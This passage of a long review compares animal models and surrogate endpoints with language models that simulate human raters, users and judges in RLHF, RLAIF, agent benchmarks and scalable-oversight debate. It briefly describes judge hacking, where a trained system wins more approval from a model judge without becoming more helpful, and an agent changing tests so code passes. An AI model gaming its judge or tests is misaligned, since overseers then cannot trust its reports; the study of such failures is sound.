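# Lessons from Failed Animal Models for Using Simulated Humans in AI Oversight

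## Stand-ins for people in medicine and in AI oversight

A stand-in is anything that people measure or consult in place of the thing they care about. Medical researchers use stand-ins because the direct experiment is often slow, expensive or forbidden, so they study rats instead of patients, or measure blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly ask a language model to respond as a person would when rating an answer, trying out a product or refereeing an argument, tasks they once gave to people. Medical researchers have had decades to learn when stand-ins mislead, and AI researchers are only starting to borrow their vocabulary for the problem.

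*Logical fallacies in animal model research* (Sjoberg, 2017) defines an animal model as an animal similar enough to a group of people, in body or behaviour, that findings from it may apply to them. A familiar example is the laboratory rat. Neurophysiologists record single nerve cells in rats because the method requires putting electrodes into living brain tissue, which research rules do not normally allow in humans (Trott, *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*). Applying the results to people is an argument from analogy, and Sjoberg describes how it fails. Researchers see result A in both people and the animal, then find result B in a new experiment on the animal alone. They assume that people would show B too, but the shared result A does not guarantee this.

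A surrogate endpoint is another kind of stand-in. An endpoint is the outcome that a clinical trial measures. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, defines a surrogate endpoint as one that replaces a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Blood pressure is the standard example. Many trials of various drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a new trial can measure pressure instead of counting strokes, enrol fewer patients and finish sooner. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 per cent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

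The FDA grades these measurements by the evidence behind them. A "candidate" surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good mechanistic rationale but too little clinical data to be validated. It can support only an accelerated approval, after which further trials have had to confirm the benefit. A "validated" surrogate has strong clinical evidence that a treatment's effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Statisticians have a stricter formal test, the surrogacy condition, which requires that once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help predict the true outcome. Even a validated surrogate is valid only within its context of use, meaning the exact decision, population and conditions for which it has been checked.

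An animal model replaces the patient, while a surrogate endpoint replaces only the outcome. A simulated human is a language model asked or trained to answer as a person or group of people would. It can replace both, answering in the person's place and providing the verdict used to measure whether an AI system was helpful or honest. AI developers could therefore repeat the mistakes medicine has made with either kind of stand-in. Trott makes the comparison with animals directly, proposing language models as model organisms for studying language, and notes that psychologists already rely on another limited model organism, the English-speaking university student.

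### Where human judgment enters AI development

People's judgments enter first through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt and two answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and then adjust the language model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. The usual link between choices and scores, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and lets the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

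P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Equal scores give an even chance, and a gap of 2 gives the better answer about an 88 per cent chance of winning.

Collecting large sets of good comparisons from human annotators is expensive. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model to choose between answers instead, so the simulated human here would replace the annotator. In the notation of the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an AI probability of preferring y₁ replaces the human one. A well-known version is Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and principles from a list that people wrote (the "constitution"),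 then selects the better answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) also tested a version without a reward model, which took scores directly from an off-the-shelf language model during training.

The feedback model in that procedure does not have to be asked to imitate a person. It is a model judge, which means a language model that scores outputs or chooses between them, whether or not it plays a human part. It still does a job that people used to do, and it brings a risk that a rat does not, because the system in training adapts to it. Judge hacking occurs when a trained system wins more approval from the judge without becoming more correct or more helpful.

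Realistic tests of AI agents also need people. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, and if the task is to change a customer's order, the test requires a customer. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays the customer while the agent follows a company's policy. Its successor, τ²-bench, also lets the customer act on the system it shares with the agent. A simulated human in this role is called a user simulator. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that user simulators are now also being used in training, where an agent learns from long runs of conversation with them. It gives an example of how a simulator can spoil the exercise. If the simulated customer volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, the agent never has to gather that information, which was part of the task.

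Developers often use a user simulator both to take part in the conversation and to rate the service afterward. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore compares 31 simulators with 451 people in both roles. A simulator could be adequate in one role and poor in the other.

Judges in oversight experiments are unusual stand-ins because they represent future human overseers, who are partly hypothetical. Researchers on scalable oversight study how humans could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less expert judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI expert argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. They can replace the human judge with a weaker language model at far lower cost. *Humans Correct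 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports 5 experiments with a total of 507 human judges and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges.

Most such model judges are given no human persona. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) calls these judges "naive" and describes them as the conventional choice in earlier oversight studies. It compares them with judges whose personas are copied from the participants in a human experiment, including their age, gender, education, political stance and beliefs about COVID-19 vaccines and masks. Only the persona judges are simulated humans in the strict sense.

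Human judgment is also needed to decide what an AI system should value. People wrote the principles in Anthropic's constitution, and a developer or government that wants wider consent for such rules can survey the public or convene an assembly. Here a simulated human would replace the citizen. The most ambitious form is the digital twin, a simulated human built from one real person's recorded answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines twins that represent a citizen's political preferences and act as assistants or intermediaries in democratic decisions. Other simulated citizens are based on much less information. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) draws on a real South Korean deliberation over two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and describes each participant only by age, sex, province, occupation, party and first survey answer.

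Researchers disagree about how far this replacement should go. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) trains models to write critiques on behalf of participants in a group decision, but only for simulation, such as trying out a voting procedure in advance. It rejects using the models as substitutes for human accountability. *Habermolt* (2026) is about delegating the deliberation itself to AI representatives. Poor simulation is a more serious problem in that setting, because it misstates what a citizen wants in an actual decision rather than just wasting some research time.

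### Predicting a person, predicting a population, and being right

Writers on simulated humans often fail to distinguish three tasks that require different evidence: predicting what particular people would say, predicting the average or spread of answers in a population, and judging what is correct, which may have little to do with what anybody says.

The model that best predicts individuals may not match the population's overall split or give the correct answer. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, 60 say yes and 40 say no, and the correct answer is no. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone gets 60 individuals right but misses the 40% who said no. A model that assigns 60 yeses and 40 noes at random matches the split exactly, but on average gets only 52 individuals right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A model that predicts "no" for everyone gives the correct answer, but it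 gets only 40 individuals right and misses the 60% who said yes.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) surveys the published validation studies, which test simulations against either individuals or group averages. One project built simulations from in-depth interviews with 1,000 people and checked how well each simulation reproduced that person's own survey answers. Another tested group averages by comparing language models' estimates with the measured effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments. A good result on group averages does not justify letting a digital twin vote on a person's behalf.

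A stand-in should reproduce the target judgment, which is the judgment that a specified group of people would make under stated conditions. An example is the verdict that adults without scientific training would reach after reading a ten-minute debate. Ground truth is the correct answer or the real outcome, which those adults may well miss. The two are easily confused in RLHF, because annotators choosing between two poems express a preference, while annotators choosing between two sums give a right or wrong answer. When software can check the sum, developers can reward the checked answer without using a judge.

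Confusing a judge's accuracy with its resemblance to people does the most damage in oversight experiments. Experimenters score the judge against ground truth, but they want to learn how often *people* would reach it. If human judges are correct 70 per cent of the time after a debate, a model that is correct 95 per cent of the time is a better judge than they are but a poor simulation of them. A model might also score well because its training data contained the answer, and a human judge because of prior knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* controls for both possibilities, so that any gain in accuracy after the debate can be attributed to the debate.

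### Face, construct and predictive validity

Researchers who study depression in animals asked early on what would make a stand-in good enough, partly because their case looked unpromising, since a monkey cannot report despair. In 1969, McKinney and Bunney argued that an animal model of depression was feasible. They relied on experiments in which infant rhesus monkeys, separated from their mothers, first screeched and cried and then became inactive. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) explains that McKinney and Bunney defined depression for this purpose by observable signs, such as social withdrawal and weight loss, and set the inner mood aside.

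McKinney and Bunney listed five requirements for an animal model: symptoms analogous to the human ones, behavioural changes that observers can measure, agreement between observers, a response to the same treatments, and reproducibility. Later authors routinely credit them with a different list of four: that the model share the human disorder's causes, biochemistry, symptoms and treatment. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, found only two of those four in the original paper.

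Willner (1984), in *The validity of animal models of depression*, used the list of four but objected to requiring that an animal match the causes and biochemistry of depression, because scientists still disagreed about both. He proposed three sets of criteria instead, for face, predictive and construct validity, and applied them to eighteen animal models then in use. Five could be assessed only for predictive validity, and only six had a potential claim to all three kinds. Most researchers in the field still start from his scheme.

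Face validity means that the stand-in looks or behaves like the thing it replaces. Willner set a stricter standard for animal models of depression. The animal should resemble depressed patients in several ways, and it should show nothing that clinicians do not see in those patients. The similarities should be specific to depression and occur together in some real group of patients. Antidepressants should also work in the animal only, or better, when given over a long period. A simulated judge has face validity if its scores and stated reasons read like those of the people it replaces.

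A stand-in has predictive validity when its results forecast results in the thing it replaces. In Willner's version, a valid model identifies antidepressants of pharmacologically diverse types, makes no errors of omission or commission, and ranks drugs by strength roughly as clinical experience does. Van den Berg describes an omission as a false negative, where the model misses a drug that works in patients, and a commission as a false positive, where it passes a drug that does not. A model must avoid both errors, because it could avoid false negatives by passing every substance or false positives by rejecting every substance. Some tests popular in Willner's day detected known antidepressants well enough but also passed stimulants and antihistamines.

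Learned helplessness, an animal model of depression, is an example of this scoring. Dogs given electric shocks they could not escape later put up with shocks they could have escaped. Several types of antidepressant reversed this passivity, so the model did well on omission. It also did well on commission, because the tested drugs that do not help depressed patients did not reverse the passivity, although nobody had tried every likely false positive. The model did less well on face validity, because helplessness also accompanies other psychiatric disorders.

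The ranking requirement was hard to apply to antidepressants because most common ones work at doses of 75 to 150 milligrams a day, which leaves little ranking to reproduce. The doses of antipsychotic drugs, by contrast, span three orders of magnitude. Similarly, a simulated judge that correctly ranks a very good chatbot above a very bad one has passed only the easy version of the test. Applied in full to AI oversight, the criterion requires that changes which make an AI system better or worse in the target people's judgment also make it better or worse in the simulated judge's, and that changes which don't affect those people's judgment don't affect the simulated judge's verdict.

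Construct validity came from psychology. Belzung and Lemoine report, from a personal communication, that Willner took the idea from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Cronbach and Meehl wanted to know how to validate a test of something like anxiety, for which no single measurement is the accepted standard. Suppose a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures *proneness to anxiety*, it might instead measure academic ambition, and deciding between these explanations requires a pattern of further results.

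For Willner, an animal model of depression has construct validity if researchers can interpret unambiguously both the animal's behaviour and the feature of depression it models, the two are homologous (produced by the same underlying process, not just similar on the surface), and the feature has an established empirical and theoretical connection with depression. A simulated judge has construct validity if its verdicts have the same relevant causes as those of the people it replaces. For example, it should approve an answer because the argument is sound, not because the answer is long.

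Cronbach and Meehl also described how a stand-in can replace the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometers matched those judgments fairly well, different observers read them the same way, and they gave regular melting points. Eventually a theory of heat explained why they worked. After that, nobody corrected a thermometer by touch. A model judge might in principle replace human raters as the standard in the same way, on questions that have a correct answer. But people had independent evidence for trusting thermometers over touch, and a model judge's disagreement with people is not by itself evidence that the model is right.

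Scientists have never agreed on which kind of validity should come first. Geyer and Markou, in *Animal Models of Psychiatric Disorders*, argue that reliability (getting consistent results) and predictive validity are the only necessary and sufficient criteria for using a model. They equate scientific understanding with the ability to predict. They consider face validity unnecessary and sometimes misleading. They also think it is circular to require construct validity at the start, because it presupposes knowledge of the causes that researchers build animal models to discover. Prediction, in their account, can involve any variable that affects the animal and the patient in similar ways, not only drugs.

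Sarter and Bruno put construct validity first, and van der Staay, Arndt and Nordquist (2009) agree in *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*. They argue that researchers establish predictive validity with existing drugs, so a model selected that way may fail to detect a treatment that works on a new principle. They add that when a disorder has few effective drugs, researchers have hardly anything to check the model against. Geyer and Markou concede much of this about models validated only on known drugs.

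For simulated judges, which side of the dispute is right depends on how much the intended use differs from the cases already checked. A developer can test predictive validity with a human anchor sample, a random sample of cases that real people also judge, and can use the same sample to correct the simulated judgments. As long as new cases resemble that sample and people keep judging some of them, Geyer and Markou's standard seems sufficient, and it has the advantage of being achievable. It gives much less assurance when the next AI system produces arguments unlike any in the sample, or arguments that no human judge can follow. Those cases require some explanation of why the judge agrees with people, and Geyer and Markou are probably right that such an explanation is rarely available. Both sides can accept van der Staay and colleagues' point that no model is valid for all purposes, and that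 researchers validate an interpretation of a model's results for a specific use.

Belzung and Lemoine thought that each of Willner's three criteria covered too much, and proposed five main criteria, which they subdivided to make nine in all. Homological validity covers the choice of species and strain. Pathogenic validity covers how the illness develops, and separates early influences that make an animal vulnerable from later events that trigger the disorder. Mechanistic validity covers the process that produces the symptoms. Face validity is divided into behaviour and biological markers, and predictive validity into induction (whether the same causes bring on the condition) and remission (whether the same treatments relieve it). They insist on assessing mechanism and appearance separately, because one mechanism can produce different symptoms in different bodies. They also put similarity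 of meaning above physical likeness, so that a rat's fear of a cat, for example, can correspond to a person's fear of a white bear.

The distinction between induction and remission applies particularly well to simulated judges. Flattery, false confidence and fabricated citations can mislead human judges, and a rebuttal or a chance to check the source may correct them. A simulated judge could fall for the same tricks but fail to recover when people do, or recover when they would not, and an average agreement rate could hide either fault. Current checks address these faults unevenly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists the usual checks on simulated users as similarity to human language and behaviour, consistency with the assigned user description, and agreement with human assessments of the agents under test. The first measures face validity, and the third measures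 part of predictive validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies older psychological standards to language model research, warns against a "face-validity shortcut" that treats surface plausibility as enough. It requires a simulation to reproduce the relevant human distributions or experimental effects, even when researchers change the prompt wording, the task design or the human benchmark population.

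## The case for replacing human judgments with simulated ones

Researchers who favour simulated judgment mainly cite its predictive validity. Language models have forecast what people went on to say and do, sometimes as well as human experts. Supporters also argue that simulated answers should be compared with the human answers a developer or social scientist could afford to collect, which will contain errors too.

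### What human data costs

*Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) quotes Jacy Anthis, a researcher at the University of Chicago, who calls research on people "time-consuming, expensive, and hard to replicate". *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that representative samples are hard to recruit, that people who ignore a survey may differ from those who answer it, and that those who answer tend to adjust their replies towards what others would approve of.

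AI developers have similar trouble with their raters. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), two people comparing the same pair of chatbot answers picked the same one only about 66 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. The paper's simulated raters cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the price of human raters. Human raters are scarcer when judging takes expertise. Few people can compare two mathematical proofs, for example, and those who can have limited time.

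Designers of clinical trials accepted surrogate endpoints for much the same reason. On this view, an imperfect simulation is good enough if it leads to decisions about as good as those based on real raters, who are inconsistent and underpaid, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

The largest test covers 70 survey experiments, which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. All were run on nationally representative American samples and preregistered, so the experimenters had fixed their plans in advance. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, for example about vaccines, and others do not. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards. The 70 experiments provided 476 such effects from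 105,165 participants.

Hewitt and colleagues described hypothetical Americans to OpenAI's GPT-4, showed it the same messages and questions, and calculated simulated treatment effects from its answers. These correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and human forecasters did no better.

GPT-4's training data might have included the results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted before its training cutoff. The correlation stayed high. Hewitt told Miller that "the LLM could make fairly accurate predictions even for entirely novel experiments". This check is harder to repeat on newer models, because their training data includes more of the studies and some of these models search the web. Hewitt thinks researchers may need an archive of experiments that have never been online.

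*Nature* later published a revised version with Ashokkumar as lead author, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also produced high correlations. The revision adds a second archive of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many interventions at once) with 606 effects. Correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

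GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the sizes of effects than at ranking them. Bickley, an economist who commented on the *Nature* version, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation can't reveal this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The doubling hardly matters when choosing which of five messages to try first, but a researcher who relies on a doubled prediction to plan a study will recruit only about a quarter of the participants required, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. Bickley also reports that averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts beat either source alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and the forecasters make partly different mistakes.

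Smaller tests have mostly given similar results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, compared forecasts of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of the older GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested predictions of field experiments, which study what people do in real settings. According to *The AI interviewer*, these predictions were about 78 per cent accurate over 276 experiments.

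The gap concerns interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* also describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76 per cent of main effects but only 47 per cent of interactions. Oversight researchers often want to know about interactions, such as whether a confident tone misleads judges more on hard questions than easy ones.

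Even a sceptic can accept much of this. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, expresses bafflement at the "hot startups and hundreds of research papers" devoted to simulated respondents, but does not object to using models for forecasting. A forecast concerns future events that can be counted, such as votes cast, and can be made without interviewing voters. Recht's doubts are about measurement, where the target is a fuzzy state of mind and no later count can show who was right. The survey experiments fall between the two, because GPT-4 was forecasting a number that the experimenters had recorded, but that number summarised attitudes.

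### Predicting particular people

A digital twin has to match a particular person, and average effects give little information about individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games and took part in five experiments, then answered survey questions again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model a person's interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would on the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and circumstances.

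Anthis and colleagues describe the twins as 85 per cent as good at predicting participants' survey answers as the participants' own answers from two weeks before. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. In the November 2026 revision of the study, participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers and the interview twins matched 69.4 per cent, a ratio of 87 per cent, slightly above the older figure. A twin that scores 85 per cent on this scale still gets roughly three answers in ten wrong.

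The ratio is also less impressive when compared with the result of a simpler method. A model given only participants' demographic details matched 60.4 per cent of their answers, which is 76 per cent of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. Interviews added nine points, and combining them with survey answers brought the total to 72.8 per cent. Self-consistency also isn't a strict ceiling on accuracy. If someone says yes at random 60 per cent of the time, their answers on two occasions will match only 52 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 60 per cent of the time.

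A comparison with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, gives better evidence that the twins captured individuals. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one on 75 per cent of answers and with the real person on only 61 per cent. The simulation based on both interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one on 64 per cent and with the real person on 73 per cent. Some of the agreement with the real person was retrieval, since the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten. They supported an inference for about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues also deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript and found that accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent, so a much shorter interview might be enough.

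The twins did badly on the economic games, in which choices affected how much money people received. Their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people value but not how they act on those values when incentives change. The evidence for using twins to report people's opinions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using them to predict people's conduct.

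In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on human behaviour. They built the model, Centaur, by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing, and Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training (these are geometric means calculated from the published log-likelihoods).

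Centaur kept its advantage when a familiar game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, when a choice between two options became a choice among three, and when the questions tested logical reasoning, which the extra training had not covered. Centaur also shared a human weakness, which counts as a success for a stand-in because it is supposed to go wrong where people do. In a game that involved predicting another player, it was right 64 per cent of the time about human players and 35 per cent of the time about artificial ones, and the original participants had shown the same pattern.

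Most of these scores measure only how well a model predicts a person's next choice from that person's actual earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which Centaur played through three kinds of task on its own. It behaved much as people do, averaging 54.1 points in one game, compared with 52.8 for people. They propose using Centaur to prototype experiments, for example to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants a study needs. GPT-4's doubled effects are a reason for caution about estimating participant numbers this way, even when a model predicts the next choice accurately.

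### Whether the known faults can be fixed

Anthis and colleagues accept many of the complaints about simulated people. Their reply is that the faults are "tractable", and they name five.

The first fault is a lack of diversity. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that number, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Language models nearly always ask for 19 or 20, whereas people's requests vary widely, with a median of 17. The second fault is bias, by which Anthis and colleagues mean systematic inaccuracy about particular groups. They point out that ordinary efforts to make models fair can worsen it. A model that represents half of chief executives as women will simulate the Fortune 500 badly, because 90 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives were men in 2024.

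The third fault is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, which comes from training models to be agreeable assistants. The fourth is "alienness", a failure of construct validity in which a model gives human-looking answers by a process unlike human thought. The last is poor generalisation to questions and populations unlike those already studied.

For the first three, they suggest prompting with interviews instead of a line of demographic facts, training on data from past experiments, or asking the model to predict as an expert would instead of playing the person. Later results support some of these remedies. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, such as answers that vary too little and effects that come out too large. Combining interviews with surveys closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between demographic simulations and real people, and the spread of answers rose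 from 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread. None of the eight distortions disappeared. In the five experiments, the typical simulated effect was still 4.9 times too large, down from 8.2.

Training on past experiments helps too. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that after training on these responses, a fairly small model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36 per cent better in studies outside the training data.

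Calling alienness and generalisation tractable assumes that future research will succeed. *Position* advises, among other things, reassessing alienness as the tools for inspecting models improve, and generalisation as models get better at it. Anthis told Miller that solving the two may require a general theory of how language models work, which nobody has. Anthis and colleagues are therefore modest about present uses, recommending simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm because people will be tested later. Replacing the raters in a training run, or the judges in an oversight experiment, would go well beyond that recommendation.

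### AlpacaFarm and simulated raters

AlpacaFarm is the most direct attempt to show that simulated raters can be useful in AI training. In 2023 the leading companies had published little about how they trained models on human feedback, and academics studying the process could not easily afford the human comparisons it required. Dubois and colleagues built a cheap imitation of the whole procedure, with language models replacing the human annotators.

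The first simulated rater was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with human annotators 65 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with one another, which met the usual standard. But it was too consistent, and experiments with it gave misleading results about over-optimisation, where further training keeps raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving.

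The researchers therefore made the simulation noisier. They created 13 raters by using different language models and varying the prompt's format, its examples and the number of cases in a batch. Then they reversed a random 25 per cent of the verdicts. This would cut a rater's agreement with people from 65 per cent to about 57.5 per cent (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575). The noisier raters predicted individual human verdicts less accurately, but they were better stand-ins for a human workforce because a training method has to cope with human raters' inconsistency.

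Dubois and colleagues went beyond measuring agreement. They ran the competing training methods twice, once with simulated raters for both training and evaluation and once with people for both, and compared the resulting rankings. Across eleven models the rankings correlated at 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Some of those models came from elsewhere, so only their evaluation differed between the two versions. Without them the correlation was 0.94. The simulation also reproduced over-optimisation.

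This is close to Willner's requirement that an animal model of depression rank drugs as clinical experience does. It is much better evidence than a 65 per cent agreement rate, because it tests what happens when researchers change something. But it covers only a limited use. The methods all started from one small model, LLaMA 7B, and Dubois and colleagues wanted only to find the best method. They expected developers to then use that method to train the final system on human feedback.

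In the same year, Lee and colleagues went further and used AI preferences to train the system itself, a method called RLAIF. User simulators now supply whole conversations for agents to learn from. AlpacaFarm's rankings don't validate either practice, because a simulation can identify the best training method and still be an unsafe target for training.

### Matching people and judging better than people

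Supporters of simulated judgment make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that simulations match people. The second is that models judge better than people, so a developer loses nothing by leaving people out. A model that satisfies one claim can fail the other as a result. If a model answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and people answer 70 per cent of them correctly, the model and the people can agree on at most 75 per cent.

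Most of the evidence so far supports the first claim, including the comparisons with experts. When GPT-4 equalled human forecasters, both were predicting how other people would respond. The second claim needs results like those in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, which reports that language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience studies with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 63 per cent for neuroscientists. The models were scored against the studies' actual findings, not on whether they reasoned or erred like neuroscientists. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, persona judges were right more often than the human judges they imitated, which suggests that they are good judges but imperfect imitations.

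To support a claim that simulated verdicts match human ones, a developer has to specify which people and conditions the claim covers, then compare the two sets of verdicts on cases that weren't used to build the simulation. The natural benchmark is how closely a second sample of the same people would match the first. The simulation should reproduce the spread of human verdicts and their characteristic mistakes, and its verdicts should shift when the human ones do. AlpacaFarm's rankings met this last criterion, while Hewitt and colleagues' effect sizes met it only partly.

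To show that a model's judgments are better than people's, a developer needs ground truth that comes from neither the model nor the people it is compared with. The developer has to show that when the two disagree, the model is usually right and hadn't seen the answers in training. This is feasible for a sum or a completed experiment. It is hardest for questions that no available expert can settle, which are the ones that make scalable oversight necessary. On questions of preference, such as what rules citizens would accept for an AI system, the developer can claim only that the model's answers match people's.

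## The case that simulated people cannot stand in for real ones

Sceptics' main objection to simulated judgment concerns construct validity, so they can accept nearly every correlation that its supporters cite. If a model trained to predict text agrees with people for the wrong reasons, its past agreement is no reason to trust it when conditions change. Conditions usually do change, because social scientists run experiments that nobody has run before and developers need judgments of new AI systems whose answers differ from those of older ones.

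### Similar words with different meanings

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* on how machine learning generalises. Engineers can expect a trained model to handle new inputs that resemble its training data. For a language model, they argue, resemblance depends on tokens, the words and fragments of words that it processes. Two sentences can share almost all their tokens and mean opposite things, so a model may respond similarly to both when a person would not.

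Schröder and colleagues tested this on moral judgments, where a 2023 study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. They took 30 of those scenarios and wrote a second version of each, changing a few words in ways that greatly altered the meaning. In one, cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him became cutting it off to "shave" him. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets. They told both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that these were not errors.

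| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People disapproved of a runner who took a shortcut to win a marathon (−2.51) and mildly approved of one who ran on the course in order to win (1.22). GPT-4o-mini gave the two runners −3.8 and −3.9. It also rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners almost as highly as one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners. A judge with this fault would be dangerous in oversight because an AI agent can report honest work and cheating in nearly the same words. For example, it might report changing the code so that the tests pass, which is its job, or changing the tests so that the code passes,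 which is cheating.

Models can also respond to instructions that don't affect people. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) cites reasoning tasks in which adding the instruction "let's think step by step" improved the models' answers but not people's.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that many of the new scenarios made little sense. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, somebody closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 variations of their own, changing details such as the harm done and whether it was intended, and collected ratings from 727 Americans. Ratings from four models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, correlated with the human ratings at 0.89 to 0.95.

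The complaint about the mosquito is fair, but the marathon runner example is not confusing. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. A high correlation is easier to get than it sounds when the scenarios range from cruelty to kindness, because a model only has to tell the extremes apart. Dillion and colleagues point out that some difference is inevitable. When they randomly split their human raters in half, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points, but GPT-5's typical error was about 1 point (the square root of its mean squared error).

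Schröder and colleagues showed that these four models failed on these items. Their title makes a more general claim, which depends on the theory about tokens. Their results fit that theory better for some models than for others. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings about three times as much as GPT-4o-mini did, but still not in the way people did. A fault that varies this much between models looks more like something engineers could reduce than a limit on every language model.

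### Agreement without shared causes

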